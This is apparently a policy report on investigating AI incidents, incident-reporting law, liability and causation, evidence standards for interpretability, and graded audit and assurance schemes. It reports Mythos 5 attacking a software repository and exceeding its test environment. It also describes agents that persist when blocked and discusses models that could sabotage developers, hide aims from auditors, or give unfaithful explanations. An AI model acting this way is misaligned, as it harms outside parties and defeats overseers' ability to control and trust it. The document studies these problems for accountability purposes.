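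METR's freedom to publish may matter as much as its access to information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. Investigators also have a reason to avoid offending a company if they need its permission to examine the next incident.

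Air accident investigators have more independence. Under the international rules for civil aviation, the state where an accident happens is normally responsible for investigating it. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, and a final one within a year if possible. In the United States, manufacturers and airlines contribute expertise, but the National Transportation Safety Board runs the investigation and determines the probable cause. No comparable body has the power to take a developer's records of an AI incident.

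Investigators can usually find fixable causes of a pilot's error from cockpit recordings, training records, working hours and the design of the controls, without examining the pilot's neurons. Investigators of AI incidents have similar evidence, with the great advantage that they can rerun the model from any moment in the record.

### What the law requires

The reporting rules for advanced models set short deadlines for a first report. Of the three sets of rules below, only the European one calls for an analysis of causes.

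| Rules | First report | Analysis of causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The code asks for a root-cause analysis, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved |
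| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None; a short description is enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | None; a short description is enough |

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The EU rules in the table cover the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

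California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's attack on the software repository injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't have qualified, even though Anthropic considers it serious. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses needs a broader definition.

The deadlines for first reports are realistic because a first report needs only the logs and the configuration. Anthropic's analysis of causes came 48 days after it stopped the evaluations, and AISI's took almost three months. A rule requiring an explanation within 15 days would have produced something like the July interpretation that Anthropic later withdrew. It's better to require the facts quickly and the causes later, with any early explanation marked as provisional.

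The EU code's root-cause analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including inputs and safeguard failures. A developer can get most of this information from logs, configuration records and resampling. The code does not require the developer to explain the mechanism inside the network that produced the outputs. Anthropic could not have explained this for Mythos 5, even with full access to the model.

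## Assigning liability

A court can make a company pay for harm its model caused even if nobody can explain the mechanism. Courts have long decided cases about medicines whose side effects scientists could measure but not explain. What the injured person must prove depends on the claim. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, while strict product liability requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The injured person may also have to prove that the carelessness or defect caused the harm, or that somebody knew of the danger or intended the harm.

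| Legal question | Usual evidence | When the model's internals could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Duty and breach | What the company knew, what it tested, and which precautions it could have taken | Reading activations would have been a cheap and effective precaution |
| Defect | The harmful output, users' reasonable expectations, or a safer design | The safer design works by reading or changing activations |
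| Causation | Reruns with and without the alleged fault, and evidence about the injured person | The alleged fault is in the weights, and no version without it exists |
| Knowledge or intent | Company documents, test results and complaints | The company had already seen an internal sign of the fault |

### How certain a court must be

In most civil cases in the United States and England, the claimant has to show that each part of the claim is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50%. This standard treats making an innocent company pay and leaving an injured person without compensation as equally bad mistakes. The bank's approval formula also gives a threshold of 50% when the two losses are equal.

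Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally decline to put a number on this, but the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, which California requires for punitive damages.

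Civil courts elsewhere in Europe often require more than a showing that a claim is over 50% likely to be true. A German judge, for instance, normally has to be convinced that it is true. The same evidence about a model can therefore be enough to establish liability in San Francisco but not in Munich.

### Care and defects

A company's duty often depends on what it could have foreseen. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The relevant facts, what the gunman typed and what OpenAI's monitoring picked up, are in the company's records.

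To decide whether a company was careless, American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, an approach that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. If a monitor costs $100,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 3% to 1%, it prevents $200,000 of expected loss a year, so a company that leaves it out looks careless. If the monitor is a probe that reads the model's activations, the court would need to know the probe's error rates, but not how the rest of the network works.

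Courts have two main tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, argue in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT failed this test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. A jury can decide whether it did largely by reading his conversations with ChatGPT.

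The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. In many states, the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design, which for a chatbot could be a filter, different instructions or a version with different training. Experts can run both designs on the harmful conversation. They can also run them on ordinary conversations, because a chatbot that refuses most harmless requests isn't a reasonable alternative. Evidence about the model's internals becomes necessary if the proposed alternative acts directly on them, for example by steering the model away from flattery.

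California makes this easier for claimants. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. That is harder for the company to prove if nobody can explain why the model behaves as it does.

### Whether a court has to find intentions in a machine

Some legal claims depend on the defendant's state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents the statement, there may be no person with that state of mind.

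Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that depends on intention could leave people without a remedy for harm from AI. They recommend the objective standards that many areas of law already use. A court can ask whether conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or treat an actor as having intended the foreseeable results of its conduct, without finding out what the actor had in mind. Responsibility stays with the people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI. In their view, a company shouldn't be able to escape liability by replacing an employee with an AI agent that has no intentions.

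The incidents of 2026 support this approach. Investigators with full access to Mythos 5 spent weeks trying to determine what it believed about its surroundings and could not. It is much easier to judge whether a careful operator would have checked that the test environment was disconnected from the internet.

Gervais and Nay (2026), by contrast, point in *The Phantom Agent* to experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, but they don't want to make AI systems legal persons. Their approach would not necessarily require evidence from activations, because persistence and strategy are visible in behaviour. For example, a court could consider whether an agent looks for another route each time someone blocks it, whatever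 its internal states are.

The two approaches differ most where intention separates a lawful act from an unlawful one. In American commodities markets, for example, traders may cancel an order, but they may not place one that they already intend to cancel. If an AI agent does the trading, a court following Ayres and Balkin could ask whether the firm took reasonable steps to prevent manipulative patterns of orders. A court that instead asked whether the agent had planned to cancel might find the agent's activations useful, though regulators usually infer a human trader's intention from trading records.

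Legislators could also address the agent's conduct directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the laws that apply to people. Someone would still have to decide how to test whether an agent complies with laws that refer to knowledge or purpose.

In practice, claimants tend to argue that the company had a guilty state of mind. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents people suing OpenAI, describes the release of ChatGPT as a "deliberate and voluntary decision" to put a dangerous product on the market. Proving this requires emails, test reports and complaints.

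A finding from a model's internals could help show that a company had been warned about a risk. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported internal signs that Mythos 5 represented its actions as crossing a line. Someone later harmed by the model's destructive behaviour could cite that report as evidence against the company. Whether the interpretability tools were right would matter less than whether a careful company would have investigated. Because such findings could be used against them, companies may have a reason not to look inside their models.

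### Calculating whether the fault caused the harm

An AI agent on a home computer deletes a family's only copies of their photographs. The company had instructed it to free up disk space without asking, and the family claims that this instruction was a fault. An expert reruns the agent many times from the moment before the deletion, with and without the instruction, keeping everything else the same. The agent deletes the photographs in 8% of reruns with the instruction and 2% without it.

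In 1,000 reruns of each kind, that would be 80 deletions with the instruction and 20 without it. At most 20 of the 80 would have happened anyway, so the probability that the instruction caused the deletion is at least:

(8% − 2%) / 8% = 75%

This is above the 50% that an American or English civil court requires.

The 75% is a minimum because the reruns don't show how many deletions would happen both with and without the instruction. The probability is exactly 75% if every deletion that happens without the instruction would also have happened with it. If the instruction sometimes prevents a deletion, fewer of the 80 would have happened anyway, and the probability is higher. The probability would be 98% if the outcomes with and without the instruction were statistically independent. The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published a general proof of such bounds in 2000.

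The probability that the fault caused the harm exceeds 50% whenever the fault more than doubles the rate of harm. In 1995, a federal appeals court applied this doubling rule to claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. The studies in that case compared different groups of people, so the claimant's own risk might have differed from the average. Reruns of an AI model start from the record of the disputed case, which removes much of that doubt.

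The calculation needs enough reruns to give a precise estimate. If 100 reruns of each kind produce 8 deletions and 2 deletions respectively, the results are compatible with anything from no effect to a minimum probability of about 95%. With 1,000 of each and the same deletion rates, the range narrows to 60–85%. A civil court doesn't have to require 95% statistical confidence, but the company's lawyers could attack the smaller experiment much more easily.

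The expert also has to use the same version of the model, with the same instructions, settings, tools and stored memories that it had on the day in question. The court should therefore order the company to preserve these before it replaces or retires the model. If the fault influenced a conversation over several months, rerunning only the last reply will miss its earlier effects. Rerunning the whole conversation requires a simulated user, who may react differently from the real one.

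Reruns are even less informative about what a person would have done. In the photograph case, the agent's action was itself the harm, but a claimant who blames an injury on a chatbot's advice also has to show that the advice made a difference. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the fault produced the advice and a 60% chance that the advice led to the injury. If the two are independent, the chance that the fault caused the injury is only 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. Evidence that the advice made a difference would have to come from the injured person's life, and examining the model could not replace it.

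The basic calculation doesn't require interpretability, because both rates come from counting what the agent did. An attribution graph of one deletion couldn't supply either rate.

Understanding the model's internals could be useful when the alleged fault is in the weights. An expert can't remove the effects of bad training data as easily as deleting an instruction from a prompt. The best comparison would be with a version trained without the data, but the developer may not have one. Researchers might instead suppress the representation they think is responsible and rerun the model. The court would still need to know how often the failure occurs with and without the suppression, and would need evidence that the suppression hadn't changed something else.

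A minimum of 75% would not satisfy the criminal standard, because it leaves up to a one in four chance that the agent would have deleted the photographs anyway. The true probability might be 98%, but a prosecutor can't rely on the assumption that is worst for the defendant. The minimum would reach 91% only if deletions were 11 times as frequent with the instruction as without it, for example 8% against about 0.7%. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, which these rates can't establish. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). A prosecution would probably depend much more on what people at the company knew than on how ChatGPT works.

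### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software such as AI systems, even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

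Claimants who can show their claim is plausible may ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. It can also make the company present complicated evidence in a form people can understand. The company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. This would cover a table of similar incidents but probably not thousands of new reruns, so a claimant might need a court-appointed expert to carry those out.

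The court presumes that the product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, or if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. These safety rules include any legal requirement to keep logs. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

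The most important presumption for AI applies in technically complex cases. A claimant who still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after the disclosure needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The recitals give the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must give reasons for the difficulty but need not prove it or explain which features of the system make proof hard.

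If the family in the photograph case had no reruns, its evidence might be a log of the deletion and reports from other users who lost files in the same way. Under the ordinary burden of proof, the family could lose because nobody can say why the agent deleted the photographs. With the presumption, the same evidence might be enough to show a likely defect and a likely cause. The company would then have to rebut the presumption, perhaps with reruns showing that the agent deletes photographs equally often without the instruction. Without such evidence, the company would lose. The presumption doesn't improve the court's understanding of the agent, but it shifts the risk of not knowing the cause to the company, which is in the best position to investigate it.

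The presumption could help claimants a lot in Germany, where they normally have to convince the judge that a fact is true, but only a little in Ireland, where the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not". The Directive does not attach a number to "likely", but a 75% result from reruns ought to count as likely in both countries.

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. Better interpretability tools could therefore weaken this defence, even for companies that don't use them. A claimant could argue that a defect was discoverable because auditors found similar faults in *AuditBench*, though the company could reply that its defect was subtler than those planted faults. Member states may remove the defence for certain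 kinds of products, and their courts then wouldn't need to consider what interpretability could have found in those products.

The Directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of data. It compensates only individuals, and it excludes purely financial losses and some professional uses of property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses of its AI agent. The bank in the invoice example couldn't use the Directive to recover fraudulent payments and would have to rely on its contract or national law. The businesses that Mythos 5 attacked would have the same problem.

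The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. The recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring the liability rules back.

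For harm that the existing Directive does cover, an injured person doesn't always have to find out which company's component failed. If a defective model makes a finished product defective, the claimant can seek full compensation from either the model's manufacturer or the product's. The two companies can then dispute whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault. Internal evidence may be more useful in that dispute, because both sides may have the expertise and money to examine the model.

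The member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each government has reported. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there will have difficulty, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't always add a presumption that national law lacks. A product already on the market stays under the old rules unless a later software update substantially modifies it, in which case the modified version counts as a new product.

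### The American chatbot cases

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed her claims for negligence and failure to warn to proceed, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. The court treated the chatbot as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes the relevant features as the defaults, reinforcement loops and lack of safeguards, rather than the ideas in individual messages. The parties then agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

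Twelve of the cases against OpenAI are now before one court in San Francisco, which coordinated them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes *Raine* and a claim by First County Bank. A month earlier, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court in *Raine* had not yet ruled on duty, defect or causation.

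More suits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight by state attorneys general and five by private claimants, in addition to one that Florida brought in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They cite how easily its guardrails can be bypassed, warnings from whistleblowers, and the company's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. A court can judge whether OpenAI misled customers by comparing its public statements with its test results and internal warnings.

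The evidence in *Raine* has also come more from OpenAI's records than from the model's internals. In their original complaint, the parents cite the chat logs and OpenAI's moderation records, which they say show 377 messages flagged for self-harm. In an amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about suicide before it released GPT-4o, the model their son used. The experts could use reruns to test whether the change mattered, but if OpenAI applied the rules through training, they would need a version of the model trained on the older rules.

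OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it. Even a complete account of GPT-4o's internal workings wouldn't settle whether the chatbot caused his death.

### Bringing an interpretability result to court

American federal courts decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence by applying the *Daubert* test, from a 1993 Supreme Court decision in the Bendectin litigation. The judge considers whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The method must also fit the question in the case. Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely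 than not meets the reliability requirements.

An expert might offer a probe result as evidence that a model was being deceptive. Apollo Research's probes would do fairly well on error rates, but those rates came from one model in particular test situations. A judge would want to know how well the probe performs on the model in the case, with records like the one in dispute.

Natural language autoencoders would face stronger objections because their output contains invented details, and opposing lawyers would point out that Anthropic itself treated that output as weak evidence.

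| Evidence | Main strength under *Daubert* | Main objection | Most promising use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns with and without the fault | Both sides can repeat them and calculate the sampling error | Conditions may differ from the original event | Showing causation |
| Probe | Measured error rates | The rates may not apply to this model or situation | Supporting evidence about a specific property |
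| Attribution graph | Experts can test its claims by intervening | It may be incomplete, and reading it requires judgement | Explaining a mechanism that reruns have confirmed |
| Natural language autoencoder | Others can repeat the analysis | Invented details and unknown error rates | Finding something to check by other means |

A party could also try to present the output of such a tool without calling an expert. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to meet Rule 702's reliability standard if the same evidence would have to meet it when presented by an expert. A lawyer would then have to show that an autoencoder's description of a model's reasoning was reliable before presenting it to the jury. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before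 December 2027.

Proposed Rule 707 could also apply to a model's explanation of its own behaviour. American courts generally don't treat a machine's output as hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers statements by people. If a company offered Mythos 5's statements as proof that the model believed it was in a simulation, Rule 707 would give the other side grounds to demand evidence that such statements are reliable. The rule shouldn't exclude a chatbot's messages to an injured user, because the claimant offers them as the conduct that caused the harm, whether or not they are accurate.

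The coordinated cases against OpenAI are in a California state court, where neither federal rule applies. California judges exclude speculative expert opinions and require a new scientific technique to have general acceptance among specialists. That test could be harder for recent interpretability methods to meet, because a low error rate wouldn't make up for a lack of acceptance. Testimony about design has a better chance of being admitted. In 2025, a Los Angeles judge allowed most of the expert testimony in a group of cases against social media companies, as long as it focused on the platforms' design, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025).

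Reruns may be the easiest model evidence to present, but the claimant's expert needs access to the right version of the model. Federal procedure lets a party ask to test or sample electronically stored information, and California has a similar rule. A court could let experts for both sides run the preserved model on the company's computers, under an agreed protocol that fixes the number of reruns and the definition of a harmful output in advance. The experts could then measure both rates without receiving the weights.

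## Grades of inspection in other fields and in AI audits

A court can decide in each dispute how closely to examine a model, but regulators and buyers who deal with many systems need to decide in advance. Other industries have published scales for this, which usually require closer inspection where a failure would do more harm.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. Engineers assess the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. This sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet and how thoroughly the tests have to exercise the code.

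| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement in the code |
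| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose the software raises the ground spoilers, the panels that help an aircraft stop after landing, if the aircraft is on the ground and either the throttles are idle or reverse thrust is on. At Level C, one test in which the spoilers rise is enough, because it runs the command. Level B also needs a test in which they stay down. At Level A, the tests have to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests:

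| Test | On the ground | Throttles idle | Reverse thrust on | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the throttles, and tests 3 and 4 only in reverse thrust. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with 20 conditions it would take over a million, while the Level A rule requires as few as 21.

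Developers write these tests from the software's requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for. The standard doesn't ask for a measured failure rate because, as Butler and Finelli showed, nobody can confirm by testing a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

Meeting these coverage rules provides almost no evidence that a neural network works correctly. The code that runs a language model performs mostly the same additions and multiplications for every input, so a few prompts would execute nearly all of it. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, and a test that uses a weight doesn't show that the weight is right. In 2017, researchers at Columbia and Lehigh universities proposed measuring the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Fabrice Harel-Canada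 and colleagues evaluated this measure in 2020 and found that increasing neuron coverage produced tests that caught fewer defects.

Starting from the worst consequence works just as well for AI, and so does the standard's rule on independence. At Level A, someone other than the person who did the work must verify 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with five at Level C. A rule for AI could likewise require people who didn't train the model to measure a test's miss rate when the stakes are high.

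The scale depends on the initial assessment, though. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a system wrongly pushed their noses down. Boeing had rated this failure "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly. An AI company could misjudge its model's worst failure in the same way, so an outside reviewer should check that judgement before looking at any test results.

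### Security products

Buyers of IT security products can use the Common Criteria, an international standard with seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, evaluators test whether the product works as described. At EAL4, they also examine its design and source code. From EAL5, the developer must describe the design in a more structured, semi-formal way, and at EAL7 the developer must also prove mathematically that the design matches the specification.

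A Common Criteria evaluation assurance level (EAL) shows how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. A separate document, the security target, sets out what the product protects and against whom. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 for requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The certificate was accurate but not much use to someone connecting a computer to the internet. Readers could just as easily misread a high grade on an AI audit if they never saw the claim that the auditors tested.

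Evaluators also try to break the product, and higher levels require them to imitate stronger attackers. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product that it needs. Testers could use almost the same method for a chatbot's safeguards. Reporting that a filter resisted two experts for three weeks is much more informative than calling it "robust".

The upper levels suit neural networks poorly because they require the developer to explain how the design produces the security. A developer can document how many layers a model has and how they connect, but not which computations make it refuse a dangerous request. Products that reach EAL7 tend to be very simple, such as Fox-IT's data diode, which lets data through in only one direction.

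The software and hardware around a model can be that simple. For example, an evaluator could verify that a test machine has no route to the internet, the condition that failed in Anthropic's incidents. A company could therefore have strong proof about the surrounding system but only test results for the model itself.

### AI evidence about drugs

Drug companies use AI to produce some of the evidence they send to regulators. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on how to decide whether such a model is credible enough. The company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then rates the risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, it plans the checks, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

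In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go without 24-hour monitoring in hospital. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could harm patients, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing them, so the risk is medium.

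This framework suits neural networks better than the aviation and security scales because it grades how a model is used rather than how it is designed. The company can meet it with information about the training data and good results on separate test data, without explaining how the network works internally. The framework also takes safeguards into account, so the bank's invoice agent has less influence if staff must release every payment.

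But that influence can grow without any change to the model if staff stop checking the payments properly. The framework also assumes a defined role, which a public chatbot doesn't have. A developer could apply the framework to the riskiest uses one at a time, but would still have to decide what to do about uses it hadn't thought of.

FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not normally bind companies. A final version may have replaced the 2025 draft, so anyone relying on the details should check.

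### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

The FDA can approve a drug without knowing how it works. The law requires substantial evidence that the drug is effective, usually from controlled trials. Lithium has been an approved treatment for mania in the United States since 1970, and its label still lists its mechanism as unknown.

Knowing the mechanism becomes much more important when a trial is impossible. Researchers can't expose volunteers to nerve gas to test an antidote. Since 2002, the FDA has been able to approve such drugs if animal studies show that they work and other evidence shows that they are safe for people. The FDA also requires that scientists understand reasonably well how the poison causes harm and how the drug prevents it. It first used this rule in 2003, for a drug that protects soldiers against the nerve agent soman.

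In November 2025, FDA leaders proposed another exception, for treatments tailored to genetic faults too rare for a large trial to be feasible. The developer would have to identify the fault, confirm that the treatment had reached or corrected its target, and show that patients did better than expected from the usual course of the disease. Knowledge of the mechanism would thus replace some of the trial evidence, but the developer would still have to observe the result in patients.

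A well-supported mechanism can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death and these drugs suppress them. In a later trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats as expected, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

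An ordinary writing assistant, like lithium, can be judged by its results. Testers can try it on the kinds of letters people will write, and a good record may be enough. Testing whether a model would sabotage its developer once it could get away with it is more like testing a nerve-gas antidote, since nobody can safely stage the real event. Evidence about mechanisms is most valuable in such cases. The heart drugs are a reason to check that evidence against behaviour wherever possible, because suppressing a "deception" feature might make a model look honest without making it safe.

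The comparison with drugs has limits. Human bodies work in similar ways, so what scientists learn about a mechanism in one group of patients often helps with the next, but a finding about a model's internals may not apply after further training. A model may also be able to recognise that it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

### Different transparency for different people

Users, inspectors and investigators need different information about a system. IEEE 7001-2021, an engineering standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, has a separate scale for each of five groups, so a system receives five grades. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the standard.

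Information counts as transparency under the draft only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and presented in a form the recipient can understand. For each level, an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has a certain property. Level 1 requires properties that a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add. Some of the higher levels require methods that were still research topics in 2021.

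Winfield and colleagues use a care robot to illustrate what users need. At a modest level, the robot can answer "Why did you do that?" in simple language. At a higher level, it can also answer "What would you do if I fell down?", which helps the person predict its behaviour before anything goes wrong. The other four groups would need different information about the same robot.

| Group | Purpose | Less demanding requirement | More demanding requirement |
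|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Predict what the robot will do | Explain a recent action | Explain what it would do in a situation the user describes |
| Public and bystanders | Share spaces with robots and debate their use | Identify itself as a machine | Warn visitors about data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Judge whether it is safe and fit for its purpose | A specification and records of the maker's tests | Source code, everything needed to repeat the tests, and details of the training data |
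| Accident investigators | Find out why an accident happened | A record of the events before it | Details of the robot's internal decisions as well |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Give evidence and settle claims | The maker's quality certificates | Evidence of an ethical risk assessment |

Suppose the robot fails to call for help when its owner falls. A friendly explanation function won't help the investigator if the robot kept no record of what its sensors detected. Even a perfect recorder would not have helped the owner, who needed to know beforehand that the robot might not notice a fall behind the sofa. Averaging the five grades would hide both problems.

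The users' scale has a weakness when applied to language models, because any chatbot will answer "Why did you do that?" and so seems to provide the function without any effort by the developer. An explanation counts only if it is honest, and in the experiments with hidden hints, models usually didn't mention the hint that had changed their answer. An assessor would therefore have to confirm that the model gives explanations and measure how accurate they are.

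The three expert groups correspond fairly well to people who approve deployments, investigate incidents and assign liability. None of the five groups is responsible for judging whether a model has become dangerously capable. The standard also leaves whoever specifies a system to choose the grade for each group, although Winfield and colleagues note that a car's autopilot needs much stricter certification than a music recommender.

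### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification of the whole company. They differ mainly in how much the auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust, and therefore in what an audit could find or miss.

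| Level | Access and duration | What it could find | What it could miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access over a short period, often weeks, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Harmful behaviour in the system tested | A problem in a version the company didn't provide | The best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader look at the company | Staff ignoring the company's own safety policy | Records that the company has carefully falsified | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
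| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and all relevant systems and processes | Risks that arise between departments or systems | The most elaborate deception by the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with methods that work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Any significant deception by the company | A fault that neither the company nor the auditors know how to detect | Not yet feasible |

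These levels grade confidence in an audit of a company, not understanding of its model. Suppose a company sincerely believes that its model has no hidden aim and gives auditors every file. An AAL-4 audit could establish that the company was being honest, but a model that had concealed an aim from its developers might also conceal it from the auditors.

On this scale, white-box work is one part of the access auditors get. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to model internals in proportion to the audit's scope and level of assurance, along with training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, governance documents and interviews with staff. A team that had the weights for a week but couldn't interview anyone might learn a lot about one mechanism, yet it couldn't offer much assurance about the company.

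Auditors may need a model's weights without needing to interpret them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, gives the example of an audit of how robust a model's guardrails are. Auditors with white-box access to the weights can train the model further, then judge the guardrails from its behaviour by checking whether it starts to comply with dangerous requests.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when one of them fails. A bank that relies on an AAL-1 report about version 3 of an agent would then know that the report doesn't cover version 4. A graded certificate with no expiry condition could do more harm than good, because people would keep trusting it after the system changed.

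### Which level each decision needs

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for the most capable models generally and AAL-2 for the leading companies. A regulator could refine this by choosing a level for each decision. The levels proposed below are based on what each decision depends on.

| Decision | Suggested level | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a limited, reversible deployment | AAL-1 | Tests of the customer's own permissions and checks |
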